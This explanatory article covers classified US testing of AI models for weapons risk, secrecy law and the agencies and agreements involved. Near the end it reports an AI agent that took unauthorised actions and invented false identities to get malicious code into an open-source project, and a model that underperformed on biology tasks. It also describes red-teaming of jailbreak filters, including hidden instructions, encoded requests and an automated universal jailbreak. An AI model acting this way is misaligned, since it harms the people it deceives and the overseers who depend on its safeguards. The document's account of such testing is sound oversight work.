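# Classified Government Testing of Frontier AI Models for Nuclear and Biological Risk

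## What classified testing means, and why weapons questions call for it

Classified testing of AI models means running a commercial model inside a secret government computer system, so that officials and scientists with security clearances can find out whether it would help someone build a nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapon. The earliest case on the public record began in April 2024, when specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation, started questioning Claude 3 Sonnet, a chatbot model from the American company Anthropic, to see whether it would reveal dangerous nuclear information. Anthropic believed that no frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) had run in a top secret environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic,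 feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The company did not publish the findings because they were sensitive, but it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so they could run their own tests.

AI companies test their models for many other dangers and publish the scores. Weapons risks are harder to test for publicly, partly because of what a test requires and partly because of American secrecy law.

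An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can or will do. In the simplest kind, the evaluator asks a list of questions and counts how many the model answers correctly. Red teaming is less scripted. Experts probe the model as an attacker would, rewording a refused request or breaking it into innocent-looking pieces, to find dangerous answers or weak safeguards. Neither method measures how much danger the model adds, because the same answer may be available in any university library. Researchers call this added danger uplift, meaning how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful compared with what that person could do without it. A typical uplift study gives the same task to two similar groups, lets only one use the model, and compares the results. A high score on a weapons quiz doesn't guarantee any uplift, and a model with a mediocre score could provide a lot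 if it got a novice past the one step where novices usually fail.

All of these methods need a judge who knows the right answer. In nuclear weapons design, the people who know it work for the government or its laboratories and may not discuss it with outsiders. Even telling a developer which of the model's answers were right or wrong can reveal something about weapons.

### Levels, clearances and Restricted Data

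The US government sorts most of its secrets by the harm that a leak would do. Under Executive Order 13526, a 2009 presidential order, officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. To see any of it, a person needs a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation, and a "need to know", which is a reason arising from their own work. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the strict American version of need to know to the scientists who ran military research in 1940, before the army took over the bomb project, and who wanted to convince the generals that professors could keep a secret. The Energy Department has its own clearances for nuclear matters. Q can give access to any classified information, and L gives access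 to a limited and less sensitive part.

Controlled information is not classified, but only approved recipients may have it. Congress created one nuclear type in 1981 at the Energy Department's request, and it can cover security plans for nuclear facilities and weapon design details that used to be classified, according to vLex's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information*. This matters for AI because a company's engineers may be able to work with controlled information without a security clearance.

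Restricted Data is a category, separate from the classification levels, so a document can be both Secret and Restricted Data. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, as published by the NRC, the US regulator of civilian nuclear power, defines it as "all data concerning" three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, which is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. According to the US Code on govinfo, the government's publishing site, "design" covers both drawings and the research and development data behind them.

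Congress knowingly made this restriction very broad. An early draft of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but Quist recounts that the drafters found it too hard to separate the two. The 1954 Act loosened the restriction by requiring officials to release whatever could be made public without "undue risk to the common defense and security", and much of the knowledge behind civilian reactors has since been released under that provision.

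### Secret from birth

Most information becomes classified only when an official with the right authority decides that it meets the criteria in the executive order. Restricted Data is classified from the moment someone first produces it, even if the government neither owns it nor paid for it, which is why it is called "born classified" or "born secret". Quist notes that a private person may therefore work out a nuclear secret legally, but may not pass it to anyone who lacks authorisation and, without a clearance, might not even have the right to keep it. Writing around the turn of the century, Quist knew of no US statute outside the atomic energy laws that set up a programme to restrict information.

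A language model learns from a vast amount of mostly public text and can combine facts that no single document brings together. If a model worked out a correct and still secret weapon detail this way, the detail could be Restricted Data as soon as it appeared on the screen, even though no spy or leaked document was involved. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, see a "high chance" of liability under the Act when a model puts together nuclear information from public sources. They add that if the company keeps the model on its own servers, it can filter the answers, and perhaps only the outputs could be secret. If the company lets anyone download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, the weights themselves might be born secret, and nobody could recall them.

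The concern that public information can be combined into a weapons secret has a precedent in a 1979 lawsuit. The writer Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and written an article about it for *The Progressive*. The government sued to stop publication. It accepted that the underlying science was public but argued that the article contained concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", which resembles what a language model can produce from its training text. A federal judge, with some apprehension, blocked publication. The government dropped the case after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether it can restrict weapons information that private citizens work out for themselves. Quist counts it as the only lawsuit of its kind against a private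 party who refused to comply.

Lawyers and officials disagree about how automatic the secrecy is. Quist reads the Act literally, to mean that the government can release information from Restricted Data but has no power to make it Restricted Data. Under the Energy Department's rules in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, however, new information becomes Restricted Data only if it fits the definition and its release would also bring undue risk. The director of the department's Office of Classification makes that initial determination. When private persons generate the information outside a government contract, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy must decide in writing and cannot delegate the decision. The department must then announce the decision publicly, without the details, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, which reprints federal regulations.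 Such decisions are rare. The Secretary made one in 2001 about a laser process for enriching uranium, and the department's classification director could think offhand of at least one other, Secrecy News reported.

The two readings can give different answers when an AI model produces a weapon detail. If an NNSA scientist draws the detail out during a test, the department's own classification office can presumably rule on it. If a member of the public gets the same sentence from the same model at home, it may not be classified under the department's rules until the Secretary signs a document. On Quist's reading, it is classified as soon as the model produces it.

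It is also disputed whether the criminal penalties would reach AI companies. Communicating Restricted Data is a crime when the person intends to injure the United States or has reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so, and a company selling a chatbot has no such intent. Zhang and Henderson reply that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less inferred the "reason to believe" from the harmfulness of the article. AI companies have also warned in public that their models may soon pose weapons risks, which makes it hard for them to plead ignorance. Mark and Scher (2025) raise a constitutional obstacle in *Governing AI R&D*. They think that the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, probably protects text that people produce with a model, though probably not a model's weights. They also think that courts let the government classify research, and so block its publication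 in advance, only to prevent a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. A complete and correct bomb design might meet that standard, but it would be much harder to argue that a fragment does, and a chatbot is more likely to produce a fragment.

If a company tests a model on its own premises, staff who get a correct answer to a weapons question might create a secret that they could not lawfully email to a colleague. They would not know they had done so, because only a cleared specialist could tell them that the answer was correct. Anthropic says the sensitivity of nuclear information makes it hard for a private company to assess these risks alone. A classified environment consists of computers and premises that the government has approved for secret information and opened only to cleared people. The same answer can appear there without anyone breaking the law.

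### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964 the US government's Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from published literature alone. Their task was like the half of an uplift study in which participants work without an AI model. The exercise was named after analysts' worry about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to get the bomb. Most of the details come from records put online by the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified government documents.

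The experiment resembled an AI model evaluation. The physicists had to design a credible weapon with a militarily significant yield. They could ask for unclassified computing and technical help, but had to conscientiously avoid classified information. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing because, as with the examiner's marks, a judge who knows the answer can give it away without meaning to. James Frank, the Livermore weapons designer who edited the report, said this rule guarded against leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

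The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took three. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, Pipkorn left in 1966, and the final design went through a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. Dobson and Selden then gave briefings across the government, including at the CIA, the State Department and Los Alamos. Frank told them only after their last briefing at Livermore that the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of the Hiroshima bomb.

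The summary report drew attention in 2003 because it seemed to show that essentially no design secrets were left, as the historian Wellerstein (2012) recalls in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, but that conclusion is too strong. According to the Nuclear Museum, two Livermore physicists who reviewed the design found that the laboratory's own calculations, made with computer codes the young men did not have, disagreed with theirs. The censored text hides how much this mattered. Frank doubted that any three physicists could have done the same, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also produced only a paper design, and the National Security Archive still regards access to fissile material as the greatest barrier to a bomb. The experiment does provide a baseline for a model's uplift on the design problem. Very able people needed about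 three person-years without access to secrets, so a model would have to shorten that time or substitute for their talent.

The experiment was also an early example of how born secrecy affects a test. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory gave the physicists Q clearances because the Act covers most information about nuclear explosives regardless of who develops it, and without clearances they could not have kept their own work. Frank told his audiences that they could repeat two facts, that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. Everything more specific was Secret Restricted Data. When the Energy Department eventually released the reports, its reviewers blacked out the main conclusions, most of the design and the bibliography. The titles of publications that anyone could read had become secret, presumably because a list of the right ones is itself a guide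 to designing a weapon. A model that picked the same sources out of the published physics and explained how they fit together would be doing the part of the work that the reviewers hid.

### Why biology is different

Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data, because no statute makes a discovery about a virus secret from the start. The executive order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The government therefore has little power to keep such discoveries secret, as a dispute over bird flu research showed in 2011 and 2012. A federal advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to withhold details of two studies on how the virus might come to spread between mammals, but it could only make recommendations. After the scientists revised their papers, the board changed its mind, and the journals published both in 2012.

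Most of the biology that could help someone make a biological weapon is in journals, textbooks and public databases. Governments mainly keep secret their intelligence about who is trying to make such weapons and how, along with data from their own tests. A company can hire biologists, write questions from the published literature and mark the answers itself, which it can't do for nuclear weapon design. But it lacks the government's knowledge of which biological threats are real and what unpublished experiments have found. Its main worry about publishing results is an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone do harm. Prosecution is a much smaller concern.

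Secrecy law is a poor guide to where a model would do the most damage. A country seeking nuclear weapons has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard closely. Many biological starting materials are far easier to get, so making a biological weapon depends more on know-how, which a chatbot can supply. A helpful model may therefore matter more in biology, the field where companies can test most freely.

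The testing institutions divide along similar lines. NNSA relies on the Energy Department's national laboratories, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, and Sandia, which engineers their non-nuclear parts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests models for several kinds of national security risk, including biological risk, and is AI companies' main contact for such tests. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It is a government research body that examines leading models, often before their release. Neither body designs weapons or holds the nuclear secrets, so each needs the agencies and laboratories that do in order to run a nuclear test.

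## Which agencies were told to test, 2023 to 2026

Presidents have told agencies to test AI models for weapons risks through executive orders and national security memoranda. An executive order is a published instruction to federal agencies. A national security memorandum does the same for defence and intelligence matters, and can have a classified annex that only cleared officials may read. Both bind the agencies, but neither provides money, and a later president can cancel either without Congress's approval. President Joe Biden issued one of each that called for this testing. Donald Trump rescinded the order in January 2025 and the memorandum in June 2026. The public texts Trump signed that June contain no instruction to test models for nuclear or biological risk.

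### The Energy Department's first task

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Energy Department 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to plan its own tools for evaluating AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's output could pose a nuclear, biological or chemical threat, help weapons spread, or endanger energy supplies and other critical infrastructure. The department also had to develop guardrails to reduce these risks, and it could do the work only to protect against them. That restriction makes sense, because a tool that measures how well a model designs weapons could also help someone make the model better at designing them.

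Executive Order 14110 assigned testing for both nuclear and biological threats to the Department of Energy, but did not specify how the department's testers would get access to companies' models. Specialists at the department's National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, three months before the department's plan was due.

The same order also led to the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's forerunner, which opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST described the institute's task as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. Two departments could now claim some role in biological testing.

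### How Memorandum 25 divided the work

A year later, Section 3.3 of *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) clarified the roles by giving most kinds of test a lead agency. Biden signed the memorandum, usually called NSM-25 or Memorandum 25, on 24 October 2024.

The Commerce Department, acting through the AI Safety Institute, would lead the unclassified work, which was voluntary testing of models before their public release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and the risk that a model does harm on its own. An unnamed official told journalists that the Institute would also be the companies' "primary port of call" in government (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*). Commerce's list of subjects excludes nuclear risk, "the assessment of which shall be led by DOE", the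 Department of Energy.

That exception covers even unclassified nuclear tests, which Commerce staff had no safe way to mark.

The Department of Energy, acting mainly through its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), was assigned all nuclear and radiological testing, classified or not. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, was assigned the classified tests of models' hacking abilities. Classified biological and chemical testing had no lead agency, but several departments were told to write a roadmap for it and Energy was told to run a pilot project.

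The Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024), a press release from the following day, makes the department's role sound somewhat larger than it does in Biden's text. The release lists nuclear and radiological testing for the whole government and the coordination of chemical and biological assessments. Under Biden's text, Commerce led the unclassified part of those assessments, and Energy shared the planning of the classified part with the Department of Homeland Security and the AI Safety Institute.

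Any agency that tested a model had 30 days to share the results with the Institute, as far as classification rules allowed. If an agency concluded that a model could seriously harm public safety, the Institute would be the government's main channel for telling the developer. On paper, a warning from a weapons laboratory would pass through a standards agency before it reached the company, although NNSA was already working with Anthropic on its tests.

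Both the unclassified and the classified testing depended on the companies' consent. Biden called both voluntary, and section 3.3 gives no agency the power to demand a model.

### What NNSA had to build

NNSA's task was described in unusual detail but worded softly. The Energy Department had 120 days to "seek to develop" a testing capability, while the NSA had the same 120 days to develop one.

Its core was a computer infrastructure that could run classified and unclassified tests and hold Restricted Data and secret threat intelligence. Restricted Data gives testers the right answers, and threat intelligence presumably helps them ask about the steps where real weapons programmes get stuck, which may not be the ones that look hard in a textbook.

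NNSA also had to create automated evaluations, which can run without an expert, and keep updating them. These tests are easy to repeat, so testers can use the same set to compare each new model with the last. They can miss what a persistent questioner would find, so NNSA had to build an interface through which people could red-team a model by hand.

NNSA also needed the technical and legal means to move the government's own models, open-weight models and companies' proprietary models into its facilities quickly and securely. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so NNSA can carry a copy into a secret facility. Proprietary models require legal means as well as technical ones, because a company has to agree to put its most valuable property, or at least access to it, on computers that most of its own staff are not allowed near.

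The department then had to complete an initial evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the model becoming available to NNSA "at an appropriate classification level". Months of contract talks or security approvals beforehand wouldn't count toward the 30 days, so a test could meet the deadline and still come long after the model's public release.

The tests had to cover the model largely as the company built it and, where appropriate, versions that testers had improved through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected material. A chatbot that knows little about a subject may learn it from a modest amount of extra data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, and so could a thief who stole a company's model. Officials would learn little about either danger by testing only the unmodified version.

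Every year the department would send the President an assessment of its results and of whether its methods were good enough.

### The deadlines and the evidence that agencies met them

The deadlines ran from 24 October 2024. NNSA and the NSA had 120 days, until 21 February 2025. NNSA had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, for its first full evaluation. The AI Safety Institute had until the same day to try to test at least two frontier models before their release.

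All these dates fell in Trump's second term. Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it. The review covered the memorandum, because Biden had written it to fulfil one of the order's instructions, but Trump left it in force for another 16 months. Liang had thought that parts of Biden's approach might survive the change of party because the AI Safety Institute had supporters in both parties.

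The evidence is strongest for Commerce. The Institute and its British counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December, both of which covered biological capabilities. They had therefore published tests of two models four months before the deadline, although they finished testing Anthropic's model before Biden signed the memorandum.

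The evidence for NNSA is more indirect. The Claude 3 Sonnet test shows that NNSA could red-team a model ten months before the February deadline. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter for nuclear conversations developed with NNSA, so the collaboration had continued after the change of president. Neither fact shows whether the automated tests were running on 21 February, whether NNSA could receive models from several companies, or whether it finished an evaluation within 30 days. The department had to report on those matters to the President, and it could have met or missed the April date without anyone outside government knowing.

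### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with the past and said that national security had long been used as a pretext for regulation and censorship.

The testing remit changed little with the new name. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. All three were in Memorandum 25, and nuclear risk was again absent. The examples no longer included the danger of models acting on their own or the risks to civil rights that Biden had wanted the Institute to consider. CAISI would work on evaluation methods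 with Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, which left classified work to people with the clearances for it.

The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, said that the most powerful models might soon create new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It recommended that CAISI lead evaluations for these risks alongside developers and other agencies that had relevant expertise. The plan gave CAISI the lead on national security evaluations in general, while the Department of Energy led on nuclear risk under Memorandum 25. The plan's recommendations had no deadlines, however, and the memorandum remained in force as the firmer instruction.

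The plan did affect Commerce's agreements with companies. When CAISI signed testing agreements with three more developers in May 2026, NIST said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. The three were Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and the reviews would cover cybersecurity, misuse and wider national security concerns, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026).

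### Two documents in one week

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because a similar policy worried him, according to O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

Section 3 brings back classified testing of commercial models, but only for hacking. Officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified process for comparing models' "advanced cyber capabilities" on standard tests, and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

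Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Under the order, the section does not authorize compulsory licensing.

A model that was poor at hacking but excellent at explaining how to grow a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under this definition, and its developer would not be invited to share it through this framework. The order does not name the Energy Department or CAISI. It gives Commerce a consulting role through the director of NIST.

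The administration finalized the tests at about the deadline. On 3 August, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the tests would measure hacking, and that a White House official gave no immediate details of the metrics or how the government would report results. A day later, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. If officials have since added other subjects to the framework, outsiders may not find out.

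Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, three days after the order. A sentence in section 3 "rescinds and replaces" Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. This removed the requirements for NNSA's 30-day evaluations, for tests of fine-tuned versions and for building the means of testing.

NSPM-11 replaces Memorandum 25 as a policy on how the military and the intelligence agencies use AI. It covers buying the best models faster, adapting commercial ones, and ensuring that the government's own systems work reliably and that no supplier can switch them off. It has little to do with what the public might get from a chatbot. Trump did not address NSPM-11 to the Secretary of Commerce, who was among the many recipients of Biden's Memorandum 25.

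Some passages could cover testing AI for weapons risks, though none mentions nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The Energy Secretary and three other officials had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises. But their stated purpose is to protect American AI from theft and attack, including distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Officials also had to plan an "AI test range" for national security uses, if Congress funds it. The NSA and the Director of National Intelligence had to submit standard testing methods, some perhaps classified, for national security AI. Separately, the Energy Department must apply AI to national security missions through the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science.

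The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and that annex may contain a nuclear testing duty. Memorandum 25 had a classified annex too, but Biden put NNSA's testing duties in the public part, where anyone could read what the agency had to build and by when. If Trump put those duties in the annex, the public can no longer check NNSA's work against them.

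### What still has a written basis

The four kinds of test from Memorandum 25 have fared differently.

| Kind of test | Who was responsible under Memorandum 25 | Public written basis since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological, classified and unclassified | Energy, through NNSA | No specific duty in NSPM-11 or Order 14409; only the general powers and mission that Congress gave Energy and NNSA |
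| Biological and chemical, unclassified | Commerce, through the AI Safety Institute and then CAISI | CAISI's remit of June 2025 and the AI Action Plan |
| Biological and chemical, classified | Several departments to plan, Energy to run a pilot | No specific duty in NSPM-11 or Order 14409 |
| Hacking, classified | NSA | Order 14409 |

NNSA doesn't need a presidential instruction to test. Congress made reducing the danger from weapons of mass destruction part of its mission, and the Atomic Energy Act makes the Energy Department responsible for controlling Restricted Data. Both of Trump's June documents also contain the usual clause preserving departments' existing legal authority. NNSA can therefore keep testing with any company that agrees. But it no longer has a public deadline, and without a presidential order to cite, it is in a weaker position when the department decides where to cut.

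Unclassified biological testing is in a slightly better position because CAISI's remit explicitly includes it. But a Commerce Secretary set that remit by announcement, and another could withdraw it just as easily.

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). His preferred term is "super intelligence", which is apparently why some October reports write CAISI's name as CAISSI. Also on 29 September, the White House reached a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), so it is mainly about how the companies police themselves.

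In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to bring together federal AI efforts and deal with industry, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. Such a body could decide who tests for nuclear and biological risk, but giving it the job of coordinating agencies does not instruct any of them to test.

Only Congress could give the tests a legal basis that the next president cannot remove alone. Liang noted that by late 2024 committees in both chambers had approved bills to write the AI Safety Institute into law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department run a compulsory evaluation programme for advanced AI. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service still listed compulsory federal testing before release among the options Congress might consider.

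## The voluntary agreements that give the government access to models

Congress has not required testing, so government scientists can study an unreleased commercial model only if its developer lets them. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, has announced testing agreements with five companies that cover several kinds of national security risk. NNSA, in the Energy Department, has had a separate partnership with Anthropic since February 2024 that covers only nuclear and radiological risk.

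### From two agreements to five

CAISI's forerunner, the AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to let it test their models for national security risks before release, according to Axios. The agreements also provided for access after release and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Both were memorandums of understanding, which usually record the parties' intentions and rarely create duties that a court would enforce.

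On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Microsoft and xAI. The official description is a five-paragraph NIST press release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI will evaluate the companies' models before and after public release and do research with the developers. NIST had also renegotiated earlier partnerships to fit the Trump administration's priorities. These were the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

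NIST did not say which terms changed. Lutnick had told CAISI to concentrate on demonstrable risks, so the new versions may be narrower than the originals. NIST also intends the agreements to show officials "the state of international AI competition", which has little to do with safety. A company that submits an unreleased model for a weapons test therefore also shows the government how far ahead of its foreign rivals it is.

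According to NIST's press release, the agreements "support testing in classified environments". This wording suggests that the companies have accepted such tests in principle and that an agency wanting one would have less to negotiate, but it doesn't commit CAISI to a classified test of any particular model. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* went further and reported that the models will undergo tests in classified environments.

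CAISI relies on specialists from other agencies for the most sensitive questions. It brings them together in the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce, which the Institute set up in November 2024. The founding members came from the departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security and Health, and ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. The Taskforce regularly gives feedback on evaluations, and evaluators from across government may join the tests, so a company that signs an agreement with a standards agency may have its model questioned by people from the defence and intelligence agencies.

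By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since August 2024. Some were on leading models that their developers had still not released. NIST did not break the total down by subject, company or model, so outsiders cannot tell from it how many evaluations concerned weapons or how many ran on classified computers. The total may also include repeated tests of one system, because CAISI tested several versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

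Companies have commercial and political reasons to volunteer. Axios noted in November 2024 that AI developers were competing for government contracts, and that Anthropic had just begun a partnership with the defence software company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business. The Business Software Alliance, a trade body, welcomed the May 2026 agreements partly because it wants the federal government to lead on evaluating frontier models. The companies may also have wanted to avoid stricter rules. The day before CAISI's announcement, *The New York Times* reported that the administration was considering an executive order on testing models before release, and officials confirmed this to Nextgov/FCW. The order Trump signed in June kept testing voluntary and limited it to hacking.

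### Why testers want a model without its safeguards

Developers usually train a chatbot's model to refuse dangerous requests. They also run classifiers, which are AI systems that sort text into categories, to detect harmful content in its conversations. If a protected model refuses a tester's weapons question, the safeguards have worked once, but the tester still doesn't know whether the model could have answered. The tester therefore can't tell what the model would give someone who got round the safeguards or stole the model.

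For this reason developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The word "frequently" suggests that they sometimes don't, and CAISI has little power to insist under a voluntary agreement. Anthropic calls a version without harmlessness safeguards "helpful-only". In February 2026 it published a system card, the document a developer issues to describe a model's tests and risks, for Claude Opus 4.6. For the automated weapons tests, Anthropic reported the highest score that any version achieved, with or without safeguards, as an estimate of the most the model could do.

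Removing a model's safeguards does not always reveal everything it can do. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5, the helpful-only version considered refusing, or did worse than it could, on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

Timing is another difficulty. Red teaming and uplift trials take longer than automated tests, so Anthropic ran them on a snapshot of the model from earlier in its training. For Opus 4.6, the company compared automated scores to check that the snapshot was about as capable as the released model. For Mythos 5, it made no direct comparison but expected the two to be broadly similar. Government testers who want to finish before a release face the same problem, because the developer may still be changing the model. They may also have little time. CAISI and other agencies had one week to red-team Opus 4.6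 on biology, while Memorandum 25 had allowed NNSA 30 days for an initial evaluation.

A model tested without safeguards can also do harm during the test. In the summer of 2026 UK AISI reported on tests of models' hacking skills, run with internet access switched on and the developers' cyber safeguards switched off. The models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of the 122 runs, and 17 of those actions involved Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented false identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A person rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Anthropic said that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed, and it paused some outside hacking tests. Testing models for weapons risks on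 a secret network with no internet connection avoids this kind of accident, so classified testing has a benefit besides protecting secrets.

### What Anthropic gave the testers and what it got back

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of a company's side of such work. It describes how occasional consultations grew over about a year into continuing access at several stages of development. Much of the work concerned Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into doing what it should refuse to do). The two institutes tested several versions of the filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before their release.

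Anthropic gave the testers prototypes of the filters so they could look for weaknesses before the public relied on them. It also supplied models in several configurations, from unprotected to fully safeguarded. This let the testers develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against increasingly strong defences. Helpful-only versions, which did not refuse requests, let them measure precisely how harmful an answer was.

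The company also gave testers details of the safeguards' architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities, internal reports, and its detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. Testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a new wording had come closer to getting through. An ordinary user learns only that the filter blocked the request. The company and the institutes were in touch every day at critical times.

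Few real attackers would have nearly this much help. If testers with such access fail to break a safeguard, that is good evidence that it is strong. An outsider might need much longer to find a weakness that the testers find, or might never find it.

In return, the testers reported weaknesses to Anthropic. Hidden instructions and false statements inserted into a conversation could fool early versions of the filters, and some disguised or encoded requests went undetected. Anthropic patched the vulnerabilities to hidden instructions and improved its detection of disguised requests. The testers also found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for many different harmful requests. Anthropic responded by redesigning the structure of its safeguards, since blocking that one method would have left similar ones open. The testers built a system that improves attacks automatically and used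 it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. They also advised the company on what evidence it needed to judge risk, how to monitor models after release, and how to react quickly to new problems.

This is Anthropic's own account, and nearly every weakness the company describes in it leads to an improvement. Anthropic mentions no disagreement with the testers and no case in which they thought a model was not ready for release. Either may have happened, and a company that wants governments to keep cooperating would have reason to leave it out.

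Anthropic gets much less information back from nuclear testing than from CAISI's testing. NNSA gives it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information, according to Anthropic. CAISI could show the company how an attack worked, and its engineers could then repair the weakness. NNSA may be unable to show them the model's answer that raised concern. Anthropic runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own and relies on its partners for them. In August 2025, it proposed its arrangement with NNSA as a "blueprint" that any developer could follow, and promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI companies, according to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership*.

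### Britain's access and its limits

UK AISI also depends on companies' consent, since no British statute requires a developer to submit a model. Anthropic says it works with the institute voluntarily, under an agreement.

The institute can draw on the country's security agencies for expertise. When ministers renamed it in February 2025, they said it would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research arm, which has long experience of chemical and biological weapons. They also named the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and announced a joint team with the Home Office on criminal misuse. For a nuclear weapons test the institute would presumably also need the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds and maintains Britain's warheads. These partnerships help the institute ask better questions and judge the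 answers, but they do not give it the power to obtain a model.

British testers kept their access to Anthropic's models after President Trump ordered American agencies in February 2026 to stop using the company's technology. In April, UK AISI published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated cyberattack, according to MLex's *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds* (2026). In July, UK AISI judged Claude Opus 5 slightly weaker than Mythos 5, according to *Claude Opus 5* by the blogger thezvi.

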